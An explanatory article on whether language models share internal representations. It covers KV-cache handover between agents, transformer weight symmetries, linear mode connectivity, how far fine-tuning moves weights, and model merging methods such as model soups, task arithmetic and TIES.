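# Shared pretraining and the compatibility of AI models' internal representations

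## What it means for two models to share internal representations

A language model turns text into vectors (long lists of numbers), transforms them in stages, and turns the last ones back into text. The vectors in between are the model's internal representations. Loosely speaking, two models share representations if a vector produced inside one would serve the same function inside the other. This now matters in practice because people build systems out of several AI agents, which are programs in which a language model works through a task in steps. Agents that could pass vectors to each other would not have to write everything out in words.

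*Receiver-Conditioned Latent Communication gives 94% CacheBack* (Rossi, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) describes a common way for AI agents to divide the work of answering a question, such as how high the highest point is in each of the five largest US states. Three agents read two Wikipedia articles each and write summaries, and a fourth combines the summaries into an answer. Writing the summaries is slow. On questions like this, Qwen 3 8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, took a median of 73.2 seconds to read the sources and write the three summaries on one high-end graphics processor. The fourth agent also never receives any information that the summaries leave out.

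As each reading agent processes the articles, its model stores vectors for every token (a word or piece of a word) at every layer. This store, the KV cache, holds more than a summary would, and the model uses it to access earlier text when it writes. The reading agent could therefore pass on the cache itself, and the fourth agent could continue as if it had read the articles. A cache or other internal state passed from a sender to a receiver in place of text is called a latent message. In *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of such methods, Liu (2026) estimates that one token of text carries at most 15 to 17 bits, compared with more than 40,000 for the raw numbers in a single internal vector, though it is unclear how much of that a receiver can use. Caches also take up a lot of memory. Rossi and colleagues put the cache of Qwen 3 8B at 144 KiB per token, or between five and six gigabytes for 40,000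 tokens of source text, and three full caches left their receiver too little room to write an answer.

The fourth agent can use the cache if it runs the same model as the agent that produced it. Jin, Kuang and colleagues (2026), who build multi-agent systems on this kind of handover in *Agent Primitives*, say the agents must have the same parameters and the same way of encoding position, and they experimented only on agents that did. If the fourth agent ran another company's model, the cache would most likely be noise to it until something translated it. Many real cases fall in between, such as two differently tuned versions of one model. Liu sorts the cases by how closely the models are related. In this scheme, copies of one model have identical internal spaces, two tuned versions of Llama 3 have close ones, and a pair like Llama 3 and Qwen 2 needs a learned converter. This is plausible,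 but it does not show that being related is what makes the models' internal spaces compatible.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which compute vectors for each token of text. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens and replaces each with a number from a fixed vocabulary. In an example from *Automatic Prefix Caching*, a documentation page for the widely used model-running program vLLM, the question "What's in this image?" becomes ten integers, including formatting markers and a slot for the picture. Developers use different tokenizers, so two models may cut the same sentence in different places, and then the tenth vector in one model has no exact counterpart in the other.

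The model replaces each integer with a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer is a set of calculations that use weights, which are numbers adjusted during training. The layer outputs an updated vector for each token, called the token's hidden state at that layer (many papers call it an activation). *The Latent Space* (Yu, Chen et al., 2026) describes a text's passage through the model as a trajectory through these hidden-state spaces, ending when the model computes a probability for every possible next token.

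Attention is the part of a layer that lets one token's vector draw on the others. From each hidden state the layer computes a query, a key and a value. To process the current token, it takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token so far, converts the scores into proportions that add up to one, and averages the values in those proportions. With the queries, keys and values as rows of the matrices Q, K and V, and d the length of a key, the formula is

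softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where softmax is the function that turns scores into proportions. Keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, so the model keeps them and computes only the new token's. That is the KV cache. In Qwen3-4B, according to Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *See What I See, Know What I Think*, it has 288 parts, eight groups of keys and values in each of 36 layers. A model with another number of layers, or with keys of another length, cannot even load such a cache without some rearrangement.

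A dot product doesn't take word order into account. Most current models therefore use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates each query and key by angles proportional to the token's position, so that the match between a query and a key depends on the distance between their tokens. Passing a cache to another model can change the positions of its tokens. Jin and colleagues place the incoming cache after the receiver's own instructions, so if those instructions are n tokens long, they rotate each incoming key as though it were n positions later. Anyone who knows the model's RoPE settings can compute this correction exactly, so a cache that needs no other change still counts as directly usable.

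### Where a model's weights come from

Developers begin training with random initialization, which sets the model's weights to random numbers. Pretraining then adjusts the weights on a vast amount of text until the model predicts the next token well. The result is a base model, which developers seldom release as a product.

Most pretrained models are then fine-tuned, which means training them further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a way to fine-tune a model while training far fewer weights. It freezes a pretrained weight matrix W and learns two thin matrices A and B, together called an adapter, so that an input x yields xW + xAB instead of xW. *ForkKV* (Wang, Ren and Gui, 2026) reports that for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, an adapter with matrices 16 numbers across takes up about 400 megabytes, compared with 140 gigabytes for the model.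 Reinforcement learning, also used after pretraining, scores answers the model produces and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

All these methods start from existing weights. A model they produce is a descendant of its base model, and two descendants of the same base are siblings. Two models have shared ancestry if their weights go back to the same trained checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights). Models that began from different random weights are independently trained, however similar their design or data. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) makes the same distinction, counting models as related after fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, LoRA merging or pruning (the removal of some weights).

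People are most likely to misjudge ancestry in cases of distillation, where a developer trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. A student that starts from fresh random weights inherits no weights from its teacher, even though it may come to behave just like it. This difference is detectable. On small test models, a score that Thakur and Khoury computed from the weights alone perfectly separated true descendants from distilled and independently trained models. Among public models of the LLaMA-2 design, it also distinguished three documented descendants from seven models that other teams had trained independently. But a distilled student can still be related to its teacher. Distillation describes the source of the training signal, not the starting weights, so a student and teacher that both began from one base model are siblings too.

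A shared brand name also does not reliably indicate that two models come from the same initial weights. A model family is a set of models released under one name in several sizes. Its smaller models may have been made by pruning a larger one, or trained from their own random weights.

### Features, coordinates and use

Saying that two models share representations can mean that they share features, such as an internal signal for whether a passage is in French. It can also mean that they share coordinates, so that the same direction in the vector represents French in both. Or it can mean that one model can continue from the other's internal states without loss. People easily confuse these claims, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the next.

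Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, supply a case in which features and coordinates come apart completely. Multiply every query in a model by an invertible matrix Λ, and every key by the inverse transpose of Λ. Each dot product comes out as before, since

(Λq) · (Λ⁻ᵀk) = q · k

and so the altered model gives the same output as the original on every input. Its features are the original's features. Its keys, though, are different vectors, and the original model would attend to the wrong places if it loaded them. (RoPE narrows the choice of Λ without removing it.) Separate training runs also settle on different coordinates, for related reasons.

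Similar geometry also does not show that two models use their representations in the same way. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, points out that seemingly similar representations can lead to different outputs, and that similar outputs can come from different representations. On the engineering side, Bagheri (2026) argues in *Neural Interoperability Protocols* that two components need both tensors of matching shape and a common interpretation of the state that passes between them.

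The direct test is a transplant. Bagheri runs the receiver on a clean input and on a corrupted one, then puts the sender's state in place of the receiver's own, and each time notes the probability that the receiver gives to the right answer:

recovery = (p_transplant − p_corrupted) / (p_clean − p_corrupted)

A recovery of zero means the transplant did no better than the corrupted run, and a recovery of one means the sender's state worked as well as the receiver's own, so "without loss" can be defined as a recovery of one. This works only if the receiver depends on the message. A receiver that has the source text can do well with most of the cache blanked out, so Chen and colleagues test receivers with and without the text.

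### Grades of compatibility

In *Portable Semantics, Private Dialects*, Marincat (2026) graded pairs of trained systems by how much the sender's vectors must be changed before the receiver can use them. For each pair, Marincat tried the raw vectors, then a rotation, then a linear map, then a small neural network, and classed the pair by the least flexible option that worked. The grades below follow the same order, with permutation added. The last column shows how much freedom each map has when the vectors are 4,096 numbers long.

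| Grade | What happens to the sender's vector | What the map preserves | Free numbers to fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw compatibility | Nothing, apart from position bookkeeping | Everything | 0 |
| Permutation | Its entries change order | Distances, angles and single neurons | An ordering of 4,096 entries |
| Rotation | It turns rigidly, perhaps with a reflection | Distances and angles | About 8.4 million |
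| General linear map | It stretches and shears, perhaps with a constant shift | Straight lines and flat subspaces | About 16.8 million |
| Trained nonlinear translator | It passes through a neural network | Nothing in particular | As many as the designer likes |
| None | No map that anyone tried works | | |

Every permutation is also a rotation in this broad sense, and every rotation is a linear map, so each grade includes the ones above it. All the grades from permutation to the translator are forms of compatibility up to a map, a phrase that means little unless the writer specifies the map. Yao and colleagues argue that, in interpretability research generally, a claim that two representations are the same is incomplete until it specifies which transformations count as only changes of description.

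The difference between a rotation and a general linear map matters when researchers transfer steering vectors and probes between models. Researchers often steer a model by adding a vector v to its hidden states, and they read properties from those states with a probe, a simple classifier that takes the dot product of the state with a vector w. If a linear map A carries one model's states to another's, the steering vector becomes Av, but the probe becomes A⁻ᵀw. These formulas are the same for a rotation, because its inverse transpose is the rotation itself, but for other linear maps they differ, and using Aw as the probe will give wrong readings.

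Researchers disagree about how much two sets of representations can differ and still count as the same. As Klabunde and colleagues recount, Raghu and colleagues held that an invertible linear map should not count as a difference, because the next linear layer could always undo it. Kornblith and colleagues objected that this standard is too easy to meet. If the vectors have more entries than there are sample inputs, any two full-rank sets of vectors count as equivalent. With 1,000 sentences and vectors of 4,096 numbers, a perfect linear fit is therefore not evidence that two models share representations. Testing the map on inputs that weren't used to fit it avoids this problem. Marincat's systems passed each other a number from 0 to 16, and the maps had to work for eight of the numbers after being fitted on the other nine.

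Fewer grades are possible for models of different width, because a permutation or a rotation requires vectors of the same length. Such models can be related only by a linear map that changes the length, or by a translator. Researchers must also decide which layers and tokens correspond. Chen and colleagues pair layers at the same relative depth, and where the tokenizers differ, they compare tokens that end at the same character of the source text. The bottom grade, "none", means only that none of the maps researchers tried worked with the data they had.

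### The claim in a strong and a weak form

The strong claim is that latent exchange never works between models without shared ancestry. A single pair of independently trained models would refute this if a translator of any type let the receiver obtain information it had no other way of getting. The weak claim is that models without shared ancestry need a fitted translation for the exchange to work. Raw compatibility between independently trained models would refute this. *Latent Space Communication via K-V Cache Alignment* (2026) separates its experiments in much the same way, into those on models adapted from one origin and those on models with entirely disjoint training.

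The weak form may not hold for models trained to be compatible. Bagheri proposes that developers publish an interface before training, and that each then train a model to emit and accept vectors in that format. No pair of models would need its own translator. If this worked, prior agreement could replace common descent, though the weak form would still hold for models that nobody had trained to fit together.

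Under both forms, exchange may require shared ancestry, but shared ancestry may not be enough. Current practice is cautious about this. vLLM saves computing time by reusing cached keys and values between requests, but only where every token up to that point is identical. It also labels each cached block with its LoRA adapter, so two siblings with different adapters never share a cache, even on the same text. Wang and colleagues explain that each adapter changes the model's activations, which makes the caches diverge. How far they diverge, and how much ignoring the difference harms the output, are empirical questions.

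The experiments that bear on these claims test different things. Averaging the weights of two models tests whether they share coordinates, since there is no reason to expect the average of two neurons with different functions to work well. Researchers look for common features with a crosscoder, a sparse dictionary trained to reconstruct the hidden states of both models from one shared set of features. Carrying a probe or a steering vector from one model to another also tests for shared coordinates, but in the hidden states. Passing hidden states or caches between models, raw or through a translator, tests whether the receiving model can use them. In work on traits in training data, only data passes from one model to the other. A teacher model generates data, a student trains on it, and researchers check whether the student has picked up a disposition not mentioned in the data, and whether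 that happens only when both models come from the same base.

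## Why fine-tuning keeps a model's internal coordinates and a new training run does not

Take a network with one input, two hidden units and one output. One hidden unit computes relu(x), where relu is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, and the other computes relu(−x). The output is the difference between them:

relu(x) − relu(−x) = x

The network returns its input, x. Its two hidden units have incoming weights (1, −1) and outgoing weights (1, −1). Swapping the units, each with its own weights, changes both pairs to (−1, 1), and the network still returns x. But averaging the original and swapped networks weight by weight makes every weight zero, so the output is zero for every input.

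Passing hidden states between the two networks fails as well. On the input 3, the original network's hidden state is (3, 0) and the swapped network's is (0, 3). If the swapped network continues from (3, 0), it outputs −3. The networks have the same features and compute the same function, but their coordinates differ.

### Symmetries of a transformer

The swap works in any layer whose activation function (relu, for instance) acts on each unit separately. Suppose a layer with weights W and biases b feeds into another with weights V, and σ is the activation function. For any permutation matrix P,

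VPᵀ σ(PWx + Pb) = V σ(Wx + b)

because σ gives the same numbers whether the reordering comes before or after it, and PᵀP is the identity. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, count about 10^3498 such rearrangements for a small network with three layers of 512 units, and about 10^55109 for ResNet50, a standard image classifier. Every one of them computes the same function, and only the random seed determines which one a training run reaches.

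A transformer has this freedom in its feed-forward layers, which process each token's vector separately and contain most of its relu-like units. Attention allows more, because there is no activation function between the matrices that produce queries and keys. This allows the invertible change described earlier, and a similar change is possible between the values and the output matrix that follows them. A layer also runs several attention heads in parallel, each with its own queries, and adds up their results, so the order of the heads doesn't matter.

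RoPE removes most of the freedom to choose coordinates for the queries and keys. It splits each vector into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair at its own speed. A change of coordinates is still possible only if it commutes with all those rotations, which leaves a separate rotation and rescaling of each pair. In a head whose keys are 128 numbers long, this reduces the free parameters in the choice of coordinates from 16,384 to 128. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) proves that, apart from exceptional weights, an attention layer has no symmetries beyond these rotations and rescalings, the free choice of coordinates for the values, and the reordering of heads.

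Many models also let several query heads share one set of keys and values, and heads that share must then change coordinates together. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) gives the count for the shape of Llama 2 70B, with 64 query heads in eight groups. Sharing cuts the free query-key parameters in a layer from 1,048,576 to 131,072, and RoPE would cut them to 1,024. The values keep their full freedom within each group. In a KV cache, then, relabelling alone can make two models' values differ in many more ways than their keys. (Separately trained models may of course differ by more than a relabelling.)

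The hidden states have a different symmetry. Each layer adds its output to a token's hidden state instead of replacing it, and this running sum is called the residual stream. If you rotate the stream and adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, the model's output stays the same. All layers share the stream, so the same rotation must apply at every layer. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, explain that normalization limits the symmetry to rotations. RMSNorm, which most recent models use, divides a vector by its root-mean-square size, which a rotation preserves and a stretch does not. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the vector's mean, which singles out one direction and so breaks the rotation symmetry. Folding the subtraction and the learned scales into the neighbouring weight matrices restores it.

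| Part of the transformer | Changes that leave the output as it was | What restricts them |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward units | Any reordering within a layer (with relu, also a positive rescaling of each unit) | The activation function acts on single units |
| Queries and keys | Any invertible matrix per head; with RoPE, only a rotation and rescaling of each plane | RoPE, and keys shared between heads |
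| Values and output weights | Any invertible matrix per head | Values shared between heads |
| Attention heads | Any reordering | Heads that share keys must stay together |
| Residual stream | One rotation for the whole model | Normalization |

Two models can therefore share coordinates in one part of the network but not in another. Yao and colleagues point out that changing the coordinates of queries and keys has no effect on the residual stream. They apply this to KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding cached tokens according to the angles between their keys. Two models that compute exactly the same function could have different angles between their keys, so KeyDiff could discard different tokens in each.

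These symmetries can be proved from the architecture alone, so they hold for any training data. Experiments are needed to determine how training selects one of the equivalent arrangements and whether later training preserves it.

### Loss barriers and branching experiments

Averaging gives a way to detect mismatched coordinates. Let θ_A and θ_B be the weights of two networks of the same shape, and L the loss, a measure of error on some dataset. The loss barrier between them is

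B(θ_A, θ_B) = max over λ from 0 to 1 of [ L((1 − λ)θ_A + λθ_B) − (1 − λ)L(θ_A) − λL(θ_B) ]

The barrier between two networks is the largest rise in loss on the straight line between their weights, measured above a steady change from one network's loss to the other's. When the barrier is close to zero, the networks have linear mode connectivity. In the two-unit example, a network at fraction λ of the way computes (1 − 2λ)²x. Halfway along, it outputs zero for every input, so if the loss is the average squared error, the barrier is the average of x², even though the networks at the two ends compute the same function.

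The term comes from Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. They trained an image classifier for k steps, copied it, and finished training each copy with a different random order of examples and different random distortions of the images. They measured the error of 30 networks spaced evenly along the line between the finished copies, and counted a rise in error of less than two percentage points as no barrier. They repeated this for many values of k, with nine combinations of starting weights and training runs for each.

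With k = 0, the copies began from identical random weights, yet the error between them still rose to the level of random guessing in every network except the smallest, LeNet, a classifier of handwritten digits, where it rose by less than a percentage point. These barriers vanished when the copies branched after 1.5% of training for VGG-16, 3% for ResNet-20, 16% for Inception-v3 and 20% for ResNet-50. Copies that branch later have less time to drift apart, which could have explained the result, so Frankle and colleagues trained copies of two of the networks for the full length from each branch point. The barriers were indistinguishable from those in the original runs.

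In most of these networks, starting from the same random numbers was not enough to keep two runs connected. Something about the arrangement settled early in training, and after that the order of the examples no longer affected it. This is a good reason to define shared ancestry by a trained checkpoint rather than by the random numbers that training began with. These networks were image classifiers much smaller than current language models, though, so the percentages may not carry over.

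### Why fine-tuning begins with the choice already made

When training starts from random weights, no unit is set aside for a particular function. By the end of pretraining, each unit has a function that other layers depend on. Two models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model start with the same units in the same positions. For one of them to end up with two units swapped, fine-tuning would have to change each unit's weights all the way to the other's, even though the model already worked with the units where they were.

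Rotations need a different argument, because a model can rotate its coordinates gradually without performing any worse along the way. Since the loss is the same all along this path, its gradient has no component in that direction, so plain gradient descent doesn't tend to move the weights along it. Large drift is therefore unlikely, but it isn't ruled out, because training takes finite steps and the common optimizer Adam rescales the gradient separately for each weight, which can cause some movement along the path.

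Direct tests support the argument. Sharma, Roy and Dziugaite (2024), in *The Non-Local Model Merging Problem*, fine-tuned VGG-16 networks to classify aerial scenes and tissue samples. The networks stayed in one connected region of low error when they began from the same pretrained network, but not when they began from separately pretrained ones. Algorithms that search for a matching permutation can remove part of the error barrier between separately pretrained networks.

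Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give stronger evidence from a language model in *The Path Not Taken*. They rotated the coordinates of the values in two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base, and also reordered the attention heads in one of them, without changing the model's function. They then compared which weights reinforcement learning changed in the altered model and in the original. The overlap fell to chance in the two altered layers and stayed high in all the others. So the weights that reinforcement learning changes depend on the coordinates the model had when training began.

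### How far post-training moves the weights

In 2025 and 2026, several groups compared public models with the checkpoints they came from and counted the weights that had not changed. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) found that reinforcement learning left most weights unchanged, even in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, where 86% were the same after more than 8,000 training steps. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers, changed nearly all of them. *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) and Zhu and colleagues also found a gap between the two methods, but a less consistent one.

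| Share of weights unchanged | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Mukherjee and colleagues | 6–15% | 68.5–96.0% |
| Zhu and colleagues | 0.6–18.8% | 36.3–91.7% |
| Wu and colleagues | 2.3–60.4% | 46.5–85.7% |

The studies disagree partly because they define a changed weight differently. These models store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which the gap between neighbouring numbers grows with their size, from about 0.000004 near 0.0005 to about 0.00012 near 0.02. Mukherjee and colleagues and Wu and colleagues ignored any difference below 0.00001, so they could miss real changes in very small weights. Zhu and colleagues used a tolerance that scales with the weight. Both Wu and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues compared the same pair of checkpoints for DeepScaleR-1.5B, a mathematics model trained with reinforcement learning. Wu and colleagues found 77.4%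 of the weights unchanged, and Zhu and colleagues found 53.8%.

The bfloat16 format also hides small changes, so a report that 90% of the weights did not change often means that 90% changed too little to alter their rounded values. Training programs usually keep a more precise 32-bit copy of the weights and round it to bfloat16 when the model runs. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports that fewer than 1% of the rounded weights change between synchronizations in reinforcement learning, but that this sparsity appears at the rounding step and not in the 32-bit update. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), over 99.4% of the rounded weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model stayed the same at each step, while small changes accumulated in the precise copy until they were large enough to change the rounded weights.

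The fine-tuning method alone is also a poor predictor of how many weights change. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the fact that most weights stay the same mainly to training on text close to what the model would already write. When supervised fine-tuning used the model's own selected answers, 91% of the weights stayed the same. Direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, left fewer than 8% unchanged when the text was unfamiliar.

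Whether a model keeps its coordinates depends more on how far the main directions of each weight matrix turn than on how many weights change. These are the directions along which the matrix amplifies its input most. Zhu and colleagues found that they barely turned under reinforcement learning and turned substantially more under supervised fine-tuning, including in a comparison of two versions of Qwen3-14B-Base with matched mathematics scores. Zhu and colleagues also prove, under certain assumptions, that a small training step that barely alters the model's output probabilities can turn these directions only slightly. The proof covers a single step, so the evidence that the directions barely turn over thousands of reinforcement learning steps is empirical.

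LoRA limits the rank of the change to each weight matrix it adapts. A rank-16 adapter can alter a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix in at most 16 independent directions, though it may change every entry. In reinforcement learning without adapters, Mukherjee and colleagues found that few entries changed but the updates had over 99% of the maximum possible rank. Neither low rank nor a small number of changed entries limits how far the weights move, because the changes can still be large.

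A sparse update also does not guarantee that sibling models are compatible. Wu and colleagues compared pairs of models that different teams had trained from the same base with reinforcement learning, and found that their updates were nearly orthogonal in almost every layer. Averaging such models lowered their accuracy on school mathematics problems, whereas averaging two siblings trained with supervised fine-tuning raised it. This is consistent with Zhu and colleagues' finding that separate runs from one base change the same weights more often than chance would predict, because two updates can change the same weights in unrelated directions. I think the averaging failed more because the siblings had learned conflicting things than because either had lost the base model's coordinates.

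### Small weight changes and large hidden-state changes

A small average change in the weights can have a large effect if it aligns with the model's hidden states. For example, suppose an update adds uvᵀ to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, where u and v are vectors of length one. The typical entry changes by only about 0.0002. But for a hidden state pointing along v, the matrix's output changes by a vector as long as the hidden state itself. The output doesn't change at all for a hidden state at right angles to v. The update's effect therefore depends on whether real text produces hidden states with a large component along v, and fine-tuning selects for changes that affect how the model processes its training text.

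Differences also compound with depth. Let d be the distance between two siblings' hidden states when they enter a layer, e the extra difference that the layer's altered weights cause, and a the most by which the layer's own calculation can magnify an incoming difference. The distance on leaving the layer is then at most

(1 + a)d + e

Suppose each of 36 layers adds a difference of at most 0.1% of the hidden state's length (e = 0.1%). With no magnification, the total is at most 3.6%. If each layer also magnifies the existing difference by up to 10% (a = 0.1), the limit rises to about 30%. These numbers are only illustrative, and the differences may partly cancel in a real model. Differences can also spread through attention, because every later token draws on the altered keys and values of earlier ones.

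Sharma and colleagues observed growth of this kind in merged image classifiers. The distance between a merged network's activations and those of the specialized network it was meant to replace rose markedly from the early layers to the late ones. They merged models from separately pretrained bases, after permutation, so the differences between models fine-tuned from the same base may grow more slowly.

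## Averaging and adding the weights of models fine-tuned from one base

The simplest way to merge several models of the same shape is to average them weight by weight. For M models,

θ_merged = (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θ_M) / M

The merged model takes no more compute to run than one of the originals, and making it requires no training data. Tam, Bansal and Raffel (2023), in *Merging by Matching Models in Task Parameter Subspaces*, note that averaging can work well for models with the same architecture and starting weights.

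If fine-tuning leaves the base model's coordinates in place, averaging the weights of two models fine-tuned from it should produce a working model. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020), Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang fine-tuned copies of an image classifier pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They also trained networks from random weights on the same new tasks, which used chest x-rays, photographs, clip art and quick sketches. They found no loss barrier between two fine-tuned copies, and some networks with weights interpolated between the two performed slightly better than either copy. Networks trained from random weights had clear barriers between them, even when both started from the same random weights.

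The fine-tuned copies also ended closer together. Two copies trained on clip art were 178 apart in weight space, compared with 822 for two networks trained from random weights. For x-rays, the distances were 200 and 255, but only the networks trained from random weights had a barrier between them. So distance alone doesn't explain why fine-tuned copies can be averaged.

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, used this to build better models. They fine-tuned CLIP, a model pretrained on images with captions, on ImageNet 72 times with different learning rates and other settings. The best single model classified 80.38% of the test images correctly, and averaging the weights of all 72 gave 79.97%. They also made a "greedy soup" by sorting the models by accuracy on held-out images, then going down the list and keeping each model only if adding it to the average didn't lower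 that accuracy. The greedy soup used five models and reached 81.03%. Running many models and averaging their outputs gave 81.19%, but took many times the computation.

With ViT-G, a much larger image model, a greedy soup of 14 out of 58 models reached 90.94% on ImageNet, a record at the time. The gains for language were smaller. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned the language models BERT and T5 on four text classification tasks, 32 times on each, and the soups scored 0 to 0.8 points higher than the best single model.

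### Task vectors

The models in a soup all learned the same task. To combine different skills, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, worked with the change that fine-tuning makes. A task vector is the fine-tuned model's weights minus the base model's:

τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_base

Adding task vectors to the base, with a scaling factor λ, gives a new model:

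θ_new = θ_base + λ(τ_A + τ_B + …)

For example, a model might multiply each of three inputs by a weight and add up the results. Models A and B are fine-tuned from it on different tasks.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| Model A | 1.6 | 2.1 | −1.4 |
| Model B | 1.1 | 2.5 | −0.4 |
| Task vector of A | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| Task vector of B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
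| Both added, λ = 0.5 | 1.35 | 2.3 | −0.9 |
| Both added, λ = 1 | 1.7 | 2.6 | −0.8 |
| A's task vector subtracted | 0.4 | 1.9 | −0.6 |

The last step is to test the merged model and choose λ. Suppose the test for task A sets the first input to 1 and the others to 0, and the right answer is model A's value of 1.6. The test for task B does the same with the second input, and the right answer is 2.5. With λ = 0.5, which for two models is plain averaging, the merged model is off by 0.25 on task A and 0.2 on task B. With λ = 1 it is off by 0.1 on each, so λ = 1 is better.

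Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on eight tasks, including traffic signs, handwritten digits and satellite images. When they added two task vectors, the merged model kept on average 98.9% of the two specialized models' accuracy. When they added all eight vectors, the best merged model kept 91.2%.

Subtraction removed skills. Subtracting each task's vector in turn lowered a large CLIP model's average accuracy on the eight tasks from 64.8% to 19.0%, but lowered its ImageNet accuracy only from 75.5% to 72.9%. Subtraction also worked on GPT-2 Large, an early language model. Fine-tuning it on toxic comments produced a task vector, and subtracting that vector from the original model cut the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%. The model still predicted ordinary text almost as well as before. A random vector of the same size left the share at 4.8%, so the reduction depended on the vector's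 direction.

Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, explains why addition works by treating task vectors as approximate gradients. Suppose fine-tuning were a single step of gradient descent with step size η. Each task vector would then be −η times the gradient of that task's loss at the base model, and

τ_A + τ_B = −η∇(L_A + L_B)(θ_base)

Training on both tasks together would take exactly this step. But real fine-tuning takes many steps, and after the first, each model computes its gradients at weights the other model never had. The equation then holds only approximately, and there is less reason to expect it to hold as the models move further from the base.

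### Interference between tasks

Fine-tuning lowered the third weight in the example by 0.4 in model A and raised it by 0.6 in model B. If both tasks depend on the third input, no value of λ gives the right answer for both. The first weight has a milder problem. Model A needed a change of 0.6, but averaging it with model B's change of 0.1, which may have been incidental, leaves only 0.35.

In *TIES-Merging*, Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023) found both problems in real models. Keeping only the largest 20% of the changes in a task vector hardly affected performance, so most of the changes were redundant. The signs of the remaining changes conflicted even between two models, and conflicts became more common as the number of models grew. Ilharco and colleagues had found that task vectors for different tasks are close to orthogonal, but such vectors can still conflict at individual weights, because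 agreement at other weights can offset the conflicts.

TIES-merging first trims each task vector by keeping its largest changes, usually the top 20%, and setting the rest to zero. For each weight, it then adds up the remaining changes and takes the sign of the total. Finally, it averages only the nonzero changes with that sign, scales the result by λ and adds it to the base. In the example, keeping two changes out of three leaves (0.6, 0, −0.4) for A and (0, 0.5, 0.6) for B. All three totals are positive, so TIES-merging discards A's −0.4, and with λ = 1 the merged weights are 1.6, 2.5 and −0.4. The merged model gives exactly the right answer on both tests, but it has lost everything model A learned about the third input.

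Yadav and colleagues merged seven T5-Large models, each fine-tuned on a different language task. The merged model scored 59.6% with averaging, 73.3% with task arithmetic and 76.9% with TIES. The separate models scored 88.8% on their own tasks, and one model trained on all seven tasks scored 88.1%, so TIES remained more than 11 points below both. Merging two models with task arithmetic or TIES lost almost no performance, but the losses grew with both methods as the number of tasks rose.

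One experiment by Yadav and colleagues separates interference from mismatched coordinates. They fine-tuned one model for each of 11 tasks with a method that freezes the base and trains only a few vectors that rescale its activations, so fine-tuning could not have reordered any units. The TIES merge still scored only 66.4%, compared with 71.4% for the separate models. When they took the sign of each change from a model trained on all 11 tasks, the merged model's score rose to 72.0%, so nearly all the loss came from choosing the wrong direction for some changes. A poor merge is therefore weak evidence that two models have different coordinates.

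### Merging large language models

Later methods mostly refine these steps. Fisher merging, which Tam and colleagues describe, gives a weight more influence on the average if the model's predictions are sensitive to it. DARE, covered in the review *From Task-Specific Models to Unified Systems* (Ruan, Yang and colleagues, 2025), randomly undoes up to 90% of the changes from fine-tuning and enlarges the rest to compensate. Crisostomi describes a method that searches automatically for good ways to merge models and cuts the computation needed to evaluate them by up to a factor of 50.

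The results for large language models are uneven. *Extend Model Merging from Fine-Tuned to Pre-Trained Large Language Models* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) compared merging methods on three models fine-tuned from Llama 2 13B. WizardMath, the mathematics model, solved 64.2% of the school problems in the GSM8K test. Merged with WizardLM, a model tuned to follow instructions, it solved 66.3% under task arithmetic but only 15.8% under TIES. When task arithmetic was used to merge WizardMath with a programming model, the result still solved 64.7% of the school problems but scored 8.5% on a programming test, compared with 23.8% for the programming model alone.

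The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a reason to expect such surprises. Addition relies on different skills occupying roughly orthogonal directions in weight space, but the network is nonlinear, so combined changes can interact in ways that vector addition doesn't predict. The reinforcement-learning siblings that Wu and colleagues merged show that orthogonality alone isn't enough for addition to work.

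### Moving an update to the next release

Developers who fine-tune a model usually have to repeat the work when a new version of the base comes out. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues tried to avoid this in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (2025). They subtracted the weights of the Llama 3.0 8B base model from those of Llama 3.0 8B Instruct, which Meta had fine-tuned to follow instructions. They added the difference to the weights of the Llama 3.1 8B base model, with no further training.

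| Test (% correct) | Llama 3.1 base | Base plus the 3.0 update | Llama 3.1 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 56.6 | 79.8 | 86.5 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 19.3 | 29.9 | 50.3 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 21.9 | 32.6 | 31.3 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 66.8 | 65.1 | 72.9 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 36.4 | 83.3 | 80.5 |

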